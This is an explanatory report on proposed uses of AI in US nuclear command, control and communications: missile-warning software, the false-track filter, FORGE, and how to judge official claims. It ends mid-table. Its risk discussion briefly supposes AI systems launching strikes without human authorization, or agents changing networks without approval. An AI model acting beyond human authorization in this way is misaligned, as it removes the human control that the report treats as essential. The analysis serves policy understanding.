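# Proposed uses of artificial intelligence in US nuclear command and control

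## What the nuclear command system does and what is being replaced

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, procedures, sensors, command posts and links through which the United States detects a nuclear attack, decides on a response and directs its nuclear forces. Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War, and the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) is replacing large parts of the network. Officials have said that in the renewed network, artificial intelligence could process sensor data, prepare options for the president, route messages, defend networks and predict equipment failures. How much any of these uses would change the network depends on what it does today and how much of it is already automated.

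NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands. An order from the president must always get through and produce exactly the action ordered, even after an attack has destroyed part of the network. Without such an order, no weapon may ever go off. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) treats this "always/never" rule as the fixed standard for everything in the system. The rule also applies to new software, so a tool that gets real orders out faster is not an improvement if it also makes false orders easier to pass.

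### The five functions

The Pentagon's handbook divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) summarizes.

- Monitoring the situation means collecting and assessing information about friendly and enemy forces. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket launch, and officers work out whose rocket it is and where it is going.
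- Planning means writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons and other forces. Planners might rework a strike plan after an adversary moves its missiles.
- Decision making covers the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons, such as a secure call in which the president asks a commander what options remain.
- Directing forces means putting a decision into effect. Sending a launch order to a submarine belongs here, and so does sending the order to stop.
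- Managing forces covers assignment, training, deployment and maintenance: scheduling a missile crew's exercises, for example, or replacing a worn part in a radio.

In a crisis, Cortino and Murphy warn, these functions would blur together as people fought the clock and tried to reconcile conflicting reports.

### From warning to launch

An attack with intercontinental missiles might leave 15 to 30 minutes of warning, by Hays's estimate, and an attack from submarines only minutes. The first sign would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after liftoff. Ground radars pick up the missile in the middle of its flight. Satellites and radars work on different physical principles, so an event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause the same false reading in the other. The officers who assess a warning therefore want evidence from both.

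If the signs remain credible, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon convenes senior leaders in a series of secure conferences. In the early ones, they assess the warning data. A missile attack conference follows if the evidence of a launch grows stronger, and in a final conference they oversee the sending of orders. The participants include the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations and running the NC3 enterprise.

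A military aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president can choose from prepared options or from options that STRATCOM has adapted to the crisis. He then proves his identity with codes from a card kept on or near him. Nobody outside the government knows whether he would be expected to retaliate on warning alone, after the first detonations, or only once the attack was over. The government keeps this vague on purpose because it believes that uncertainty deters attackers.

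Only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes this power largely to policy tradition, first set down in a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command says it is inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Both describe the same practice. Advisers may counsel the president, but they must then transmit and carry out his order. If the command centers on the ground stop working, Hays writes, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures for passing on authority.

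Staff at the National Military Command Center, working with STRATCOM, turn the president's decision into an Emergency Action Message, the short encrypted message that carries a nuclear order to the forces. They send it over several radio and satellite paths at once. Crews check it against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must independently confirm the order and act on it. Submarines can receive the message without surfacing. Bombers can turn back after takeoff, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after launch. Most US weapons have an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, that blocks arming until it receives the right code.

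Designers built the locks to slow this sequence and leave room for a last human check. Hays points out that this may conflict with AI systems tuned for speed. In the early stages, though, better software that made the warning data clearer sooner could give the president and his advisers more time to confer.

### What the Pentagon is replacing

The size of NC3 is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3, published in May, put it at an estimated 204 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The January edition, *Defense Primer* (2026), put it at 250. Both editions attribute the number only to "some", and eight months is a short time to field 46 new systems, so the change probably reflects a different way of counting.

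The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernizing NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces cites the budget office's ten-year estimate of $946 billion for operating and modernizing US nuclear forces.

In September 2026, the Space Force retired its oldest missile warning satellites, the last two in the Defense Support Program series that began in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The Space-Based Infrared System, in deployment since 2011, has taken over their work and is itself due to be replaced by Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared. That program's first launch was delayed (Albon, 2025, *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*), and in October 2026 the Space Force was still preparing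 to field its new generation of warning systems. It is also replacing the ground software that handles the satellites' data, under a program called FORGE, for which it announced a contract award in May 2025.

Two kinds of command aircraft and the most heavily protected communications satellites are also due for replacement. The Pentagon's fiscal year 2026 budget requests below come from the Congressional Research Service, and the contract values come from Hays.

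| In service now | Replacement | Expected date | 2026 request | Known contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-Based Infrared System (missile warning) | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | First launch due in 2026; polar satellites in 2028 | $3.5 billion for all space-based warning and tracking, plus $9.4 billion assumed from a 2025 budget law | — |
| E-4B (airborne command center for the president) | E-4C | Mid to late 2030s | $1.8 billion | $13 billion |
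| E-6B (radio relay to submarines, airborne missile launch control) | E-130J, for the submarine relay only | Schedule withheld | $1.2 billion | — |
| Advanced Extremely High Frequency (protected satellite links) | Evolved Strategic Satcom | First operational use by 2032 | $1.3 billion | $2.8 billion for the first two satellites |

Several of these dates are uncertain. The 2032 target for the communications satellites comes from congressional testimony in May 2024. The E-4C date comes from Cortino and Murphy, and the Congressional Research Service does not give it. Cortino and Murphy also expect the E-130J to replace the E-6B in the late 2020s, which looks optimistic. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports that the Navy has delayed its production decision by about a year. The Navy's contractors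 are trying to reduce the weight of existing communications equipment so the new airframe can carry it. The Navy withheld the aircraft's unit cost this year, but GAO lists software at $688.69 million, or 3.03 percent of the total, which implies a total program cost of about $22.7 billion.

The Navy is extending the life of the E-6B to fiscal year 2038. The new aircraft will not take over the E-6B's other job, serving as an airborne launch center for land-based missiles. The Air Force announced a meeting with companies about a separate successor for that mission in December 2025.

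### Why old equipment limits new software

Much of the existing hardware cannot run modern software or supply it with data. Hays notes that many NC3 components are analog and that the Pentagon is only now converting them to digital. An analog circuit carries information as a continuously varying signal, so engineers have to add a converter, a data link and a computer before a program can work on it. Old digital machines are less of a problem, but they may have little memory or processing power to spare.

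The network's piecemeal growth adds to the difficulty. Cortino and Murphy describe a "patchwork" that separate services and programs assembled over decades, with integration often lagging behind operators' needs. A program that compares satellite, radar and intelligence reports needs a working connection to each source. Attackers may also use those connections, and Hays identifies the links between old and new equipment as points of exposure to malware and forged signals. Isolation has given the old equipment some protection, which modernization partly removes.

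Certification is another obstacle. Today's warning and protected communications satellites have passed a formal process meant to establish that a system will perform exactly as intended, even under attack, without introducing error or ambiguity into the chain of command. The detailed rules are classified. This process suits closed systems that seldom change. It is much less clear how it would handle software that developers retrain often and whose reliability can be expressed only as an error rate. Hays raises the same question about AI tools that combine sensor data, and adds that the Pentagon is deploying large groups of smaller satellites faster than anyone is working out how to certify them for nuclear use.

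New equipment does not automatically remove these limits. GAO found that the Navy had fixed very detailed requirements for the E-130J before development began and had no plan for an early version that it could quickly improve in steps. The program office disputes this but gave GAO no documents to support its account. The Evolved Strategic Satcom satellites seem easier to adapt. Hays says their modular design will allow for future use of AI, though that does not mean anyone has built an AI function for them.

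### Seventy years of automation in warning

Computers have helped to watch for a nuclear attack since the 1950s. In the mid-1950s, the United States and Canada built a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle to detect Soviet bombers. Around the same time, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) used one of the first computer networks to link warning information to the centers that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. SAGE's computers turned radar reports into tracks on a screen, and officers decided how to respond.

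The Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile by 1957, and the Arctic stations could not detect it. The Air Force responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which used very large radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom. Satellites added infrared warning from 1970. Engineers have since upgraded the radars with digital signal processing.

Organizational structure, rather than technology, limited this automation. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) assessed the warning, while a separate command, Strategic Air Command, would have carried out any response. This separation was meant to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

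Two false alarms exposed weaknesses in the warning system. In 1979 an error with a NORAD training tape produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a failed computer chip produced another. Both times nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. In 1979 the officers who met to assess the threat did not go on to call a missile attack conference. Later Pentagon guidance stressed the need for two independent sources of warning. The software was simple and well understood, but it did not prevent either false alarm, because the first came from the data and the second from the hardware.

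### The kinds of AI

Officials often use "AI" to describe quite different kinds of software. The older warning computers use fixed-rule automation, in which a programmer writes down every step. A rule might raise an alert if a hot spot stays above a certain brightness for a certain number of seconds and moves as a rocket would. An engineer can read such a rule, see which condition set off an alert, and test cases just above and below each threshold. But the rule covers only the situations its author thought of.

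Machine learning derives the rule from examples. To build a launch detector, developers would collect infrared recordings and label each one as a missile or as something else. The second group matters because the retired warning satellites also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, as Albon notes. The program begins with a large set of adjustable numbers and guesses the label of each recording. A training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to reduce the error. The finished detector might give a new hot spot a score of 0.97 for "missile". It may pick out patterns that no programmer could have written down, but nobody can simply read its rule off the numbers. Testers instead measure how often it is wrong on recordings that it did not train on, and this error rate is a safe guide only to conditions like those in the test.

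A large language model is a machine-learning system trained to predict the next piece of a text. Further training makes it follow instructions, so that it can summarize, answer questions, draft and plan. It could reduce forty incoming reports to half a page for a commander. Its typical failure is a summary that reads well but leaves out or makes up something important. Its answer can also change with the wording of the request, which makes it harder to test than a detector that gives a single score.

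An AI agent is usually a language model connected to tools and given a goal. The model selects an action, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to select the next action. An agent assigned to restore a broken communications link might read error logs, test a terminal and change a setting without a person approving each step. Its mistakes can therefore alter the network itself, so anyone checking the agent has to examine what it has permission to access or change, as well as how often it is right.

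A "decision aid" is software that uses any of these techniques to gather information or set out options for the person who decides. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning" to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the passage Hays quotes, Cotton does not specify whether he means a detector that scores hot spots, a model that writes summaries or an agent that acts on the network.

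## How to judge whether a described use is real, planned or only suggested

Cotton's statement to the Senate also does not make clear whether the software he had in mind existed. "Will use" could describe a finished program awaiting approval or an intention with no program behind it. Much of what officials say in public about AI in NC3 is just as ambiguous. To sort such claims, a reader can ask how firm the evidence is, whether it concerns NC3 or a related system, and how close the task is to a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

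### Five steps of evidence

Public evidence for a use of AI falls roughly into five steps, from weakest to strongest.

1. Official remark: an officer or civilian official describes the use in a speech, an interview or a hearing. This shows what the speaker considers useful, or wants an audience to hear. It commits nobody to spending money.
2. Plan or solicitation: a strategy lists the use as a goal, or an office publishes a solicitation, which is a notice asking companies for information or proposals. Someone now wants the software enough to write down what it should do, but the office can still drop the idea.
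3. Contract: a company has agreed to build or supply something at a price.
4. Reported test: somebody has run the software and described what happened.
5. Confirmed operational use: the military, or an auditor with access, confirms that crews or staff use the software in their work.

Two notices from 2026 count as plans or solicitations. TechRadar reports in *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* that the Air Force wants a single AI interface to the scattered maintenance data of its Minuteman III missiles. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data.

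A contract's value as evidence depends on what it pays for. The Space Force's contract for the first two Evolved Strategic Satcom satellites is not evidence of AI use, because their design only leaves room for it. Northrop Grumman's work in 2024 is more relevant, because the company was writing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. But in November 2026, Agahi still described the benefit as conditional on the software succeeding.

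A claim is only as strong as its best original evidence, however often others repeat it. Hays writes that the Missile Defense Agency "has experimented with" AI for picking out missile trajectories in clutter, citing a 2021 Pentagon news release headed "Vice Admiral Discusses Potential of AI in Missile Defense Testing, Operations". This sounds like a reported test, but to count it as one, a reader would need to know what the software had to tell apart, on what data, and how often it failed.

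A suggested or planned use of software does not automatically become a real one. In August 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at STRATCOM, told an intelligence conference that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating and deploying new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said that programs often fail to mature and that the military is better at developing tools than at turning demonstrations into equipment commanders depend on. Officials who admit a shortfall are usually more believable than those who promise success, although a commander may also stress what is missing for budget reasons.

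Some military uses of AI are confirmed. Scharre and Depp (2026) note in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that US forces used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. For nuclear warning, Agahi says only that the military is still "exploring" what AI could add to its existing semi-automated systems.

### Reading what officials say

Several proposals in the public debate go back to one panel at the Air & Space Forces Association's Warfare Symposium in March 2025. The defense news site TWZ attended and reported on it in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to choose the path for a message to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command, which buys space equipment, suggested using AI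 to forecast maintenance and analyze cybersecurity data. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who handles nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, assured the audience that the president would always make the decision to use a weapon.

Neuman and Rose both spoke conditionally, using the phrases "would envision" and "could be used". In the remarks that TWZ quotes, neither names a program, a budget or a delivery date. Neuman also said that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, which sounds more urgent but is no stronger as evidence of a plan. The headline, which describes AI helping to "control" the arsenal, suggests a more advanced stage than the panel described. The speakers' jobs also matter. Neuman directed his command's plans and requirements, so his idea could lead to a solicitation more easily than the same idea from a retired general.

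Officials also say what does not exist. In November 2024, Cotton told a think-tank audience that STRATCOM did not have a WOPR, the computer that almost starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*, and never would. He was ruling out a machine that makes the decision. His denial does not cover AI-enabled tools to support decisions, because a month earlier he had said, in a speech that TWZ also quotes, that "we are also developing" them.

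Prepared testimony deserves closer reading than an answer on a panel, because staff draft and review it. The written "posture statement" that STRATCOM commander Cotton submitted to Congress in 2025 is best known for a line about accelerating decisions, but a passage that Hays reproduces is more revealing. In it, Cotton wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He added that the command needed data scientists with AI expertise, and advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification. Since a command would not normally describe a gap to bridge if it had already adopted AI, this is fair evidence that in early 2025 STRATCOM did not regard AI as an established part of the core nuclear systems. Its staff may well have been using AI for other work.

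Later remarks are not clearly firmer. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reports that at STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in August 2026 Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current modernization work, but names no AI system. At the intelligence conference that month, Correll was reported as saying that AI "can" provide decision-support and wargaming tools. The change from Cotton's "developing" in 2024 and "will use" in 2025 to Correll's "can" in 2026 does not suggest a program nearing completion, although "can" is weak evidence because it comes from a reporter's paraphrase.

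### NC3, a shared system or a conventional one

Some software mentioned in discussions of nuclear AI belongs to conventional forces. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyze surveillance and intelligence data, with faster targeting as one aim. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it, but Hays notes that the Air Force has not formally made it part of nuclear operations. Evidence of what the military can do with AI in either program does not show that NC3 uses the same tools.

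Systems shared between nuclear and conventional missions are harder to classify. An infrared satellite that warns of a nuclear attack also detects conventional missiles, and new software on the ground may serve both purposes. AI could therefore enter nuclear warning through a program that nobody describes as nuclear. A reader needs to find out whether the AI's output goes to the officers who assess nuclear warnings or only to other users.

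Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's main plan for linking sensors and weapons across the services, shows how easily real, planned and suggested uses can be confused. It later became CJADC2, with a C for "combined", to bring in allies. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the strategy in 2021, and the Pentagon published an eight-page summary nearly a year later. Breaking Defense (2022) called the summary "a bit of a damp squib" because it gave little insight into how the military would make the idea work. The details are in a separate, secret implementation plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Announces Classified JADC2 Implementation Plan, Unclassified Strategy*.

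The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) gives AI a prominent place. The department expected machine learning to help speed up "the commander's decision cycle" and machines to extract and combine data directly from the sensors. It thought such tools would require leaders to approve sets of authorities in advance, which particular events would then trigger. It also wanted subordinate commanders to keep acting when communications break down.

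The passages on pre-approved authority and independent action concern joint command in general. Applied to nuclear weapons, both would be alarming because they conflict with the "never" half of the always/never rule. The strategy lists NC3 as one of five "lines of effort" but gives it a single sentence: JADC2 will "collaborate and integrate with" nuclear command and communications "where appropriate". The Department of Defense was therefore planning some connection between the networks, but it did not set out the terms. The sentence contains no plan for AI inside NC3.

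In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, present JADC2 as an example of AI integration in a section headed "Nuclear Command and Control". They set the JADC2 strategy's AI goals beside its nuclear line of effort. The strategy includes both, but the link between them is the researchers' inference.

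The inference has some support. Hays also considers CJADC2's automated threat detection and information sharing directly relevant to NC3, while acknowledging that the program focuses on conventional operations. If the networks exchange data, a summary written by a language model on the conventional side could reach a nuclear command post looking like any other report. In that case, whether anyone labels such material as AI-generated, and whether it keeps that label when passed along, would matter more than whether NC3 has its own AI program.

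### What budgets, audits and Congress add

Budget documents show how much money the Pentagon wants for a program and broadly what for. An aircraft purchase will usually appear in them, but software is harder to identify. For example, GAO's software figure for the E-130J does not separate machine learning, if there is any, from ordinary radio and navigation code. A budget line with "AI" in its name can also suggest more AI work than it funds, since the money may go to computers, data storage or staff.

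Auditors can see more than the public and have less reason to be optimistic than program managers. Fujimoto and Benz recount that in 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress, create a mechanism for sharing lessons, and identify and address the main obstacles. If the Pentagon had no adequate way to measure CJADC2's progress, official statements about that progress deserve some caution.

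Congress can require the Pentagon to report on a subject, which shows what legislators want to know, though the answer may come with a classified annex. Congress can also set policy. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which Hays quotes, states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the validation of messages from command authorities and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential order. The provision shows that lawmakers thought the risk worth addressing, but it is not evidence that anyone had built the kind of system they had in mind.

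### What secrecy hides

The most informative documents about NC3 are secret, and what is public can change. Hays notes that earlier editions of the Pentagon's nuclear handbook gave more detail about how Emergency Action Messages reach the forces and what controls apply to them. He also found no unclassified details about modern permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. If the Pentagon withholds how these locks work after acknowledging them publicly for decades, it is unlikely to publish the design of new warning software.

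The government's public inventories of its AI uses would omit a nuclear warning tool even if one existed. The 2020 executive order that first required federal agencies to publish these inventories does not apply to AI in defense or national security systems. Federal law defines national security systems to include information systems that involve the command and control of military forces, which plainly covers nuclear command and control. Later White House guidance also exempts the Pentagon from listing its AI uses individually.

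How strongly official silence suggests that a tool does not exist depends on how likely the government would be to disclose it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the Pentagon would keep a working AI tool in NC3 secret. Silence is certain if there is no such tool, so hearing nothing multiplies the odds that the tool exists by 0.9. A reader who started at even odds should still put the chance at about 47 percent.

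A new command aircraft involves contractors, budget requests and test flights, so the chance of keeping it completely secret might be one in twenty. If a reader started out thinking there was a 50 percent chance that the aircraft existed, finding no public sign of it would lower that to about 5 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a reader can draw conclusions from a lack of public evidence about aircraft when it would be unsafe to do the same for software.

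Secrecy also affects which evidence becomes public. An office that wants proposals from many companies often has to advertise, but it has no similar need to publish test results, and it has good reason to hide which software a warning center depends on. The public record will therefore probably contain many plans and few tests or confirmed uses, regardless of what the military is doing. If there is no public evidence that a system is operating, its use is unproven, but the military may still have moved beyond planning.

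### The missing policy decision

In January 2026, Hays concluded that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the "critical decision nodes" of NC3. He attributed this to prudence and "persistent strategic ambivalence". He also found that STRATCOM had begun exploring how AI could speed up human decisions in its missions.

The finding doesn't rule out a decision in a classified directive. Even without such a decision, software could reach the people who assess warnings or write plans, perhaps as an upgrade to a shared sensor system or as an office tool that analysts start using. The lack of a decision to go ahead also doesn't mean that these uses are banned.

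Later accounts are consistent with the finding. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work. They added that progress had not stopped, citing NC3 cybersecurity as an example. They are outside experts, however, and a low priority does not mean that no policy exists. In November, Agahi still treated the integration of AI into NC3 as an open question. Correll's August list, in which the Pentagon is already integrating AI, is slight evidence to the contrary, but it also covers conventional forces.

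### How close a task lies to a launch decision

Good evidence that a use exists does little to show how dangerous it would be. To judge the danger, it helps to ask who receives the software's output, who could catch a mistake using independent information, and how long they would have. A wrong forecast of when a radio part will fail goes to a maintenance planner, who may have weeks to catch it. A wrong score for an infrared hot spot goes to officers who have minutes but can also check the radar. Very few checks remain once a misleading option reaches the president, because his advisers can object but must then carry out the order.

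In his 2025 statement, Cotton promised that the United States would keep a human "in the loop", an arrangement in which a named action cannot happen until a person takes or approves it. Hays quotes him applying this to all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and briefings that shape the decision. But Cotton did not list the actions he considered critical, so it is unclear exactly which uses of AI the promise covers.

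Hays sorts possible uses into three levels of risk, which he presents as illustrations.

| Level | Possible consequences | Some of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Catastrophic or irreversible strategic harm | Strikes without human authorization; launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque models; crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative under time pressure |
| Medium | Worse decisions, more errors or instability | Rerouted communications that leave out key decision-makers; targeting aids that misread intent; sorting of information in ways that bias leaders |
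| Low | Limited direct strategic effect | Routine monitoring of forces, early-warning sensors and communications links; maintenance forecasts; training simulators |

The low rating for monitoring early-warning sensors is worth testing with an example. A program might monitor the condition of the infrared satellites and ground radars and mark each one as sound or faulty. On an ordinary day, wrongly marking a sensor as faulty leads to an unnecessary inspection. But if a satellite reports several launches while the program marks it as faulty, officers who trust the mark will discount the warning. If the attack is real, they will lose part of the little time they had. Marking a failed satellite as sound is also dangerous, because it makes a false alarm more convincing than it would be without the program.

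Agahi suggests using AI to help operators recognize when a warning comes from a faulty sensor instead of an attack. This would be valuable, since a failed computer chip caused the false alarm of 1980. But a tool that can lead officers to dismiss a false warning can also lead them to dismiss a true one, so if it is useful in this way, its strategic effect is more than limited.

If one program monitors both satellites and radars, an error in it could also make both seem unreliable, or both seem reliable, at the same time. This would remove some of the protection that two independent sources provide.

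By Hays's definitions, sensor monitoring is low risk when the results are used to schedule repairs and at least medium risk when they go to people assessing a possible attack. He may have meant only repair scheduling, since he calls the monitoring "routine". But he also says it is meant to support "situational awareness", which officers need to assess a warning.

His descriptions of the examples add to the difficulty. Most of the high and medium entries describe tasks that have gone wrong, such as rerouting that cuts out decision-makers, while the low entries describe tasks that are going well. A maintenance forecast would look less harmless if the software wrongly cleared a worn part on several relay aircraft and the crews discovered the mistake during a crisis.

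## Processing sensor data for missile warning

For the United States, a nuclear crisis would probably begin with a hot spot in an infrared image. Computers already do much of the processing that turns such a spot into a warning, and the company that writes the newest software for this says the software uses AI. AI could help a good deal in distinguishing a missile from a sunlit cloud, but much less in judging whether a launch means war.

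### From a hot spot to an attack assessment

GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) explains that a missile's exhaust has to stand out against the background of the Earth in an infrared image. Fires and sunlight reflected off clouds are also bright. Software typically estimates how bright each part of the image should be, subtracts that estimate and marks whatever remains above a threshold as a detection. A lower threshold catches fainter missiles but also marks more clouds. A machine-learning model could learn from years of images how a stretch of desert or sea looks at different hours and seasons. If this improved the estimate of the background, engineers could lower the threshold without adding false detections.

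A radar, by contrast, sends out a pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels to the object and back at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 20 milliseconds comes from an object about 3,000 kilometers away. Radar software also has to separate real echoes from noise, and a trained model might pick out weaker echoes.

One detection shows only that something was hot, or reflected a radar pulse, at one moment. To build a track, software links detections that could come from the same moving object and predicts where the object should appear next. A single satellite measures direction but not distance, so the software needs a second satellite's view, or an assumption about how missiles climb, to calculate the object's position. Tracking is difficult when objects fly close together, because the software may attach one object's detection to another's track. Machine learning could use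 differences in brightness and past movement to tell the objects apart.

Classification means deciding what the tracked object is. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a think-tank primer (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner 2025), this step relies on preset thresholds, so a strong enough heat signature or a ballistic path automatically triggers an alert. Machine learning probably has the most to offer at this step. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* gives a similar example of what AI tools "could include": an application that would help a missile warning unit instantly identify the type of missile it is tracking. That example counts as an official remark on this report's scale of evidence.

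Attack assessment means working out who fired the missiles, how many there are, and where and when they will land. Saltini and her co-authors describe software that calculates paths, impact points and time to target as soon as sensors report a launch, then compares the tracks with intelligence databases. The United States already combines sensor feeds automatically in its Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system. Once a ballistic missile's engine burns out, gravity largely determines its path, so ordinary equations predict it well and machine learning adds little. Machine learning might help recognize whether a group of launches resembles a past exercise, but Agahi doubts that AI has the political and military context to determine whether a launch is a real threat. For example, satellite data on four missiles flying from a test range toward open ocean would look much the same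 in peacetime as in the second week of a war.

### The filter for false missile tracks

Most of the tracks that reach operators are not missiles. An official Space Systems Command account, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, which works out to about five real events a month. The rest, which Sodders calls "false alarms", are tracks for operators to dismiss, not warnings to national leaders.

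A team at the command proposed using machine learning to remove many of the false tracks. The team won $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget in an internal competition, and Northrop Grumman developed the software. It would examine dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and classify the track as real or false as the data arrived. To help develop the algorithms, the developers used logs of past operations, in which the outcome of each track was known.

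In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real event. The strength of the evidence that it keeps real events depends on how many of the tracks were real. If the mix matched what operators saw, only about 83 were. Losing none of 83 is statistically compatible with a filter that loses up to about 3.5 percent of real missiles, or roughly two a year at the rate of five a month. The study may have included a larger share of real tracks, which would make the result stronger. Even if the filter removed 80 percent of false tracks and lost no real ones, 240 false tracks would remain for each real one.

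Proposals differ on whether operators would see the tracks that the software rejects. Sodders describes a tool that would reduce the number of false events presented to operators. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that when a track did not look like a real missile, the system would still show it to the operator, who would decide. Hiding rejected tracks would save operators more work than marking them as doubtful, but operators could not correct the software if it hid a real missile. Even if rejected tracks stay on the screen, an operator who has seen the software correctly reject thousands of them may stop looking closely. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

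The Space Force expected to accept the tool for operations by March 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported a plan to install it in the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System and start using it that year. Neither the Space Force nor the company appears to have announced that this happened, and the only public evidence is a reported test on stored data. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, calls the project a "concept" and promises a 70 percent reduction in false tracks instead of 80. The tool may have entered service without an announcement, or the Space Force may have dropped it as newer ground software arrived.

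### FORGE, the new ground system

The newer ground software is FORGE, short for Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution. Space Systems Command lists four parts: a framework for running applications, the applications that process sensor data, a command-and-control part, and the relay ground stations. Space Systems Command developed the framework with Raytheon. SciTec, a smaller defense company, wrote the processing applications after winning a 12-month prototype competition in 2022 and a nine-month contest for sensor-specific software in 2023.

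FORGE is partly in use. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the hardware in April 2024 and the new processing software on September 23, 2025, according to Space Operations Command, the part of the Space Force that then ran the warning satellites. The system is meant to handle data from the existing infrared satellites and their successors in several orbits. ExecutiveBiz, citing Breaking Defense, reports that an official expected it to be fully functional in 2028.

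The evidence that the system uses AI comes from the contractor. SciTec (2025) quoted Matt McHugh, its senior technical adviser on the program, as saying that the delivery included "AI/ML throughout the stack", along with new image processing and signal detection. He said this made the system more sensitive, so it could find stealthier threats sooner and follow them longer. The two Space Force announcements describe similar improvements in accuracy, speed and tracking but do not mention AI.

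McHugh's claim is plausible, since detection and tracking are natural uses for machine learning and the Space Force could easily contradict a false description of its own software. But "AI/ML" could mean anything from a large neural network to a simple statistical classifier, and SciTec gave no error rates. SciTec also had a commercial reason to sound advanced, because it had announced ten days earlier that Firefly Aerospace, a space company, would buy it. The military has confirmed that it uses FORGE, but the claim that FORGE uses AI comes only from its supplier.

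It is also unclear from the announcements whether the new software already contributes to the warnings of nuclear attack that would reach the president. Space Operations Command called the 11th Squadron its first unit to use FORGE and emphasized support for forces in the field. The squadron's parent unit provides theater warning for those forces, but also strategic warning of attacks such as an intercontinental strike.

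The amount of data will keep growing. The Space-Based Infrared System consists of ten satellites and hosted sensors, while the Pentagon plans 24 to 36 warning satellites in medium orbit and hundreds of tracking and communications satellites in low orbit. Stengel pointed out that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks. Operators could not examine every track from such a large network by hand, so they will need some automatic sorting, whether by fixed rules or trained models.

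SciTec also says it can now continuously deliver improvements to the system that crews already use. Frequent updates help when an adversary fields a new missile, but they also raise the certification problem described earlier, because a change that improves detection of one missile type may worsen it for another. After every update, testers would need to rerun a fixed library of past launches, fires and other known events and compare the mistakes with those of the previous version.

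### The Defense Innovation Unit's threat-data engine

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies for AI-based tools that would combine data from many sources, instead of one type of sensor, into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The inputs listed in the request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, include live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports. DIU says existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects, follow emerging threats and keep models of enemy weapons current.

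| Requirement | What DIU asks for |
|---|---|
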